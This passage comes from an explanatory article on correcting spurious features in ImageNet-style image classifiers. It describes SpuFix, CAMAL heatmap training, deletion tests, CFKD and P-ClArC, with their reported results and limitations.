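SpuFix, by Neuhaus and colleagues, deals directly with the empty feeder and needs no masks or retraining. It takes the neural PCA components that people have marked as spurious and removes their positive contributions $\alpha_l(x)$ from the class score:

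$$S_c^{\text{fix}}(x) = S_c(x) - \sum_{l \in P_c} \max\{\alpha_l(x),\, 0\},$$

where $P_c$ is the set of spurious components for class $c$.

Neuhaus and colleagues show a photograph of a feeder without a bird that the robust model classifies as "hummingbird" with a confidence of 0.94. The feeder component adds 5.7 points to the "hummingbird" score. Removing it divides the odds of "hummingbird" by $e^{5.7}$, or about 300, and lowers the confidence to 0.05 if the other class scores stay the same. In a training photograph of a hummingbird with a confidence of 0.93, the component adds only 1.7 points. The same calculation leaves a confidence of 0.71, so the model would still classify the photograph as "hummingbird".

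SpuFix doesn't remove the feeder's influence completely, because $\alpha_l$ measures the difference from the class average. In the hypothetical set of forty hummingbird photographs, the feeder component contributed +3.4 with a feeder and −0.6 without one. SpuFix removes the 3.4 but leaves the −0.6, so a photograph with a feeder still scores 0.6 points more than the same photograph without it.

Neuhaus and colleagues can also apply the fix to a different classifier. They run the class's training photographs through both networks and look for a direction in the new network's contributions $\tilde\psi$ that rises and falls with the feeder component:

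$$b_l \;\propto\; \sum_{x} \big(\tilde\psi(x) - \bar{\tilde\psi}\big)\,\alpha_l(x).$$

They scale $b_l$ to length 1 and remove the positive contribution along it. If a class has several spurious components, the matching directions may overlap, so an extra step separates them first.

These are some of the results on Spurious ImageNet:

| Model | Mean AUC before | Mean AUC after | Change in ImageNet accuracy (points) |
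|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 used to find the components | 0.630 | 0.763 | −0.6 |
| Robust ResNet-50 used by Singla and Feizi | 0.651 | 0.764 | −0.7 |
| VOLO-D5, a transformer trained on ImageNet | 0.882 | 0.907 | 0.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L, trained on ImageNet | 0.803 | 0.819 | 0.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L, trained on ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.910 | 0.913 | 0.0 |

Neuhaus and colleagues recommend SpuFix for any ImageNet model. It takes little effort to apply and seems to do almost no harm, but it helps most standard models only slightly. It closed 36 per cent of the first robust network's gap to a perfect AUC, compared with 8 per cent for the ConvNeXt-L trained only on ImageNet. Two networks' features probably match less closely when one of the networks is not robust. The test also favours SpuFix, because Neuhaus and colleagues chose the photographs partly for their high values of $\alpha_l$,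 the quantity that SpuFix reduces. If the component failed to detect the feeder in a photograph, SpuFix would make no correction.

### Training the heatmap itself

Another group of methods makes the network's own heatmap part of the training objective. CAMAL, which Hundal and colleagues published in May 2026, computes a Grad-CAM map for each training photograph and compares it with a segmentation mask of the object. Its loss is

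$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\lambda}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} (\beta_b - \alpha_b),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss, $B$ is the number of photographs in the batch, $\alpha_b$ is the heatmap's mean value on the object and $\beta_b$ its mean value elsewhere. The quantity $\alpha_b - \beta_b$ is the difference in means that RIVAL10 uses to score heatmaps, so CAMAL trains the network to do well on an alignment score.

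Computing a separate gradient for every photograph would make this very slow, so Hundal and colleagues add up the batch's class scores and compute one gradient of the sum. This gives the same maps because one photograph's score doesn't depend on another's features. Training still took up to 73 per cent longer, depending on the network.

Earlier methods, including those of Suzanne Petryk and others (2022) and Mayank Nautiyal and others (2025), took their target regions from CLIP's heatmaps. Hundal and colleagues found that these could be fragmented or fall on the background. They also criticise the two methods for penalising only heat outside the target, because a map that covers one whisker of a cat, or nothing at all, then receives no penalty.

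CAMAL's loss goes to the other extreme, since its second term is lowest when the map highlights the whole animal evenly. Hundal and colleagues argue that a reliable decision should draw on the entire object. But if two breeds of cat differ only in their ears, a faithful map should highlight the ears, and CAMAL would penalise it for leaving out the body.

They tested six networks, both convolutional and transformer, on breast ultrasound scans, 37 breeds of cats and dogs, and 102 kinds of flower. Averaged over the 18 combinations of network and dataset, the results were:

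| Training | IoU of heatmap and object | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.0% | 85.6% |
| Guided by CLIP's heatmaps | 5.4% | 87.5% |
| CAMAL | 61.2% | 88.7% |

CAMAL greatly improved the heatmaps and raised accuracy by about three points. Guidance from CLIP gave more than half that accuracy gain but made the heatmaps slightly worse. Much of the accuracy gain may therefore come from having an extra constraint in training, whatever region it favours. Hundal and colleagues likewise conclude that CAMAL may mainly improve the heatmaps rather than performance. They also trained networks to play four scenarios of the video game *Doom*, where CAMAL again improved the heatmaps but did not reliably raise scores.

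### A better heatmap or a different classifier

A network's heatmap can improve without any change in the features the network uses. In the four-cell drake example, the class activation map was [[2, 0], [2, 2]], with the duck's head in the top-left cell, and the water unit contributed 1.0 of the total score of 1.5.

Now suppose that training changes the filters so that the water unit still detects water along the bottom of the picture but responds in the top left cell, with the map [[4, 0], [0, 0]]. Its average is still 1, so the score is still 1.5, and two thirds of it still comes from the water. But the class activation map is now [[6, 0], [0, 0]], entirely on the duck. ResNet-50's filters reach far enough to allow this shift, and a loss that rewards heat on the duck encourages it. Nobody has shown that this happens in CAMAL's networks, but we couldn't tell from their heatmaps if it did.

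Hundal and colleagues' main evidence that the networks changed is a deletion and insertion test. Compared with ordinary training, CAMAL lowered the area under the deletion curve by 13.6 per cent and raised the area under the insertion curve by 6.4 per cent. But each network lost pixels in the order given by its own heatmap. CAMAL's maps cover the object, so the test removed the object first, which would reduce almost any classifier's confidence. An ordinary network might show the same fall if it lost the same pixels. (They also painted the removed pixels black, which can distort deletion tests.)

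A fairer comparison would test every network on the same altered images, with the object removed in one version and the background in another, using the segmentation masks that CAMAL already requires. Accuracy on new photographs from the same three datasets can't show how much a network relies on the background, because the objects still appear in their usual surroundings. In Hard ImageNet, where the researchers removed the same objects for every network, one retraining method improved the heatmaps without reducing reliance on the background, and another reduced that reliance without improving the heatmaps.

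Delzer and Bender give another reason not to judge a repair by its heatmaps. Many photographs don't contain the spurious feature, and their heatmaps can look sensible even if the classifier relies on the feature whenever it appears. Delzer and Bender instead compared five correction methods by their accuracy on images where the usual correlation doesn't hold. Methods based on explanations generally did better than the others, and Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) was the most consistent.

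CFKD changes the training data, not the heatmap. A generator changes a picture just enough to alter the classifier's prediction, and a teacher, normally a human expert, decides whether the object really changed. If the classifier now predicts "smiling" only because a watermark became bolder, the altered picture is added to the training set with its old label, "not smiling". The training set then contains examples that contradict the shortcut, even if the original dataset had none.

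CFKD needs a good image generator, and it is hard to scale to many classes because each change involves a particular pair of them. Choosing settings was also a problem for all the methods, because validation data with only a handful of exceptions to the correlation give a very unreliable measure of whether the repair worked.

### Whether to remove spurious features

Removing a spurious feature also removes any help it gave the classifier. Singla and colleagues show a photograph in which most of a matchstick lies outside the frame, but the robust model still classifies it correctly because of the flame. They contrast this with a fireboat that the same model misclassifies as an airship, apparently because of a cloudy sky.

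Their comparison of wrongly and correctly assigned photographs suggests that spurious features hurt more often than they help. In the 101 classes where the core and spurious values differed in opposite directions between the two groups, spurious features seemed to cause the errors in 84 (83 per cent) and were associated with correct assignments in the other 17.

That isn't a ratio of harm to benefit, because low core values are normal in photographs without the object, so the harmful pattern is more likely to appear. If the classifier gets a few matchstick photographs right only because of the flame, averaging them with all the other correct ones hides the effect. Counting them would require removing the flame and seeing how many correct answers were lost.

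SpuFix comes close to doing this. It lowered the first robust ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.6 points, or about 300 of ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs. Neuhaus and colleagues consider this loss a rather good sign, because several of the new errors are in classes such as "puck" and "balance beam", where the object often isn't visible in the cropped picture. The network had previously matched those labels by guessing from the surroundings. Such a guess may be useful for sorting a photo collection, but if the goal is to find pucks, it is a false alarm even when it matches the label.

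A repair also has to account for features that are spurious for one class but core for another. P-ClArC, another method in Delzer and Bender's comparison, removes a feature by projecting it out of the network's internal values for every picture and every class. If the feature is "mountain", this may help with the alpine ibex, but it removes core evidence for "valley" and "volcano". SpuFix changes only the score of the class for which people marked the component as spurious, so it can discount the mountain for the ibex and keep it for the valley.

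Singla and colleagues warn that removing spurious features completely may have unintended consequences, and advise examining each class first. The feeder is a good candidate for removal because it can make the classifier predict "hummingbird" in images without a bird. The flame is harder to judge. Candles have flames too, so the flame's value as a cue for matches depends on how often flames appear without matches in the images the classifier will be used on.
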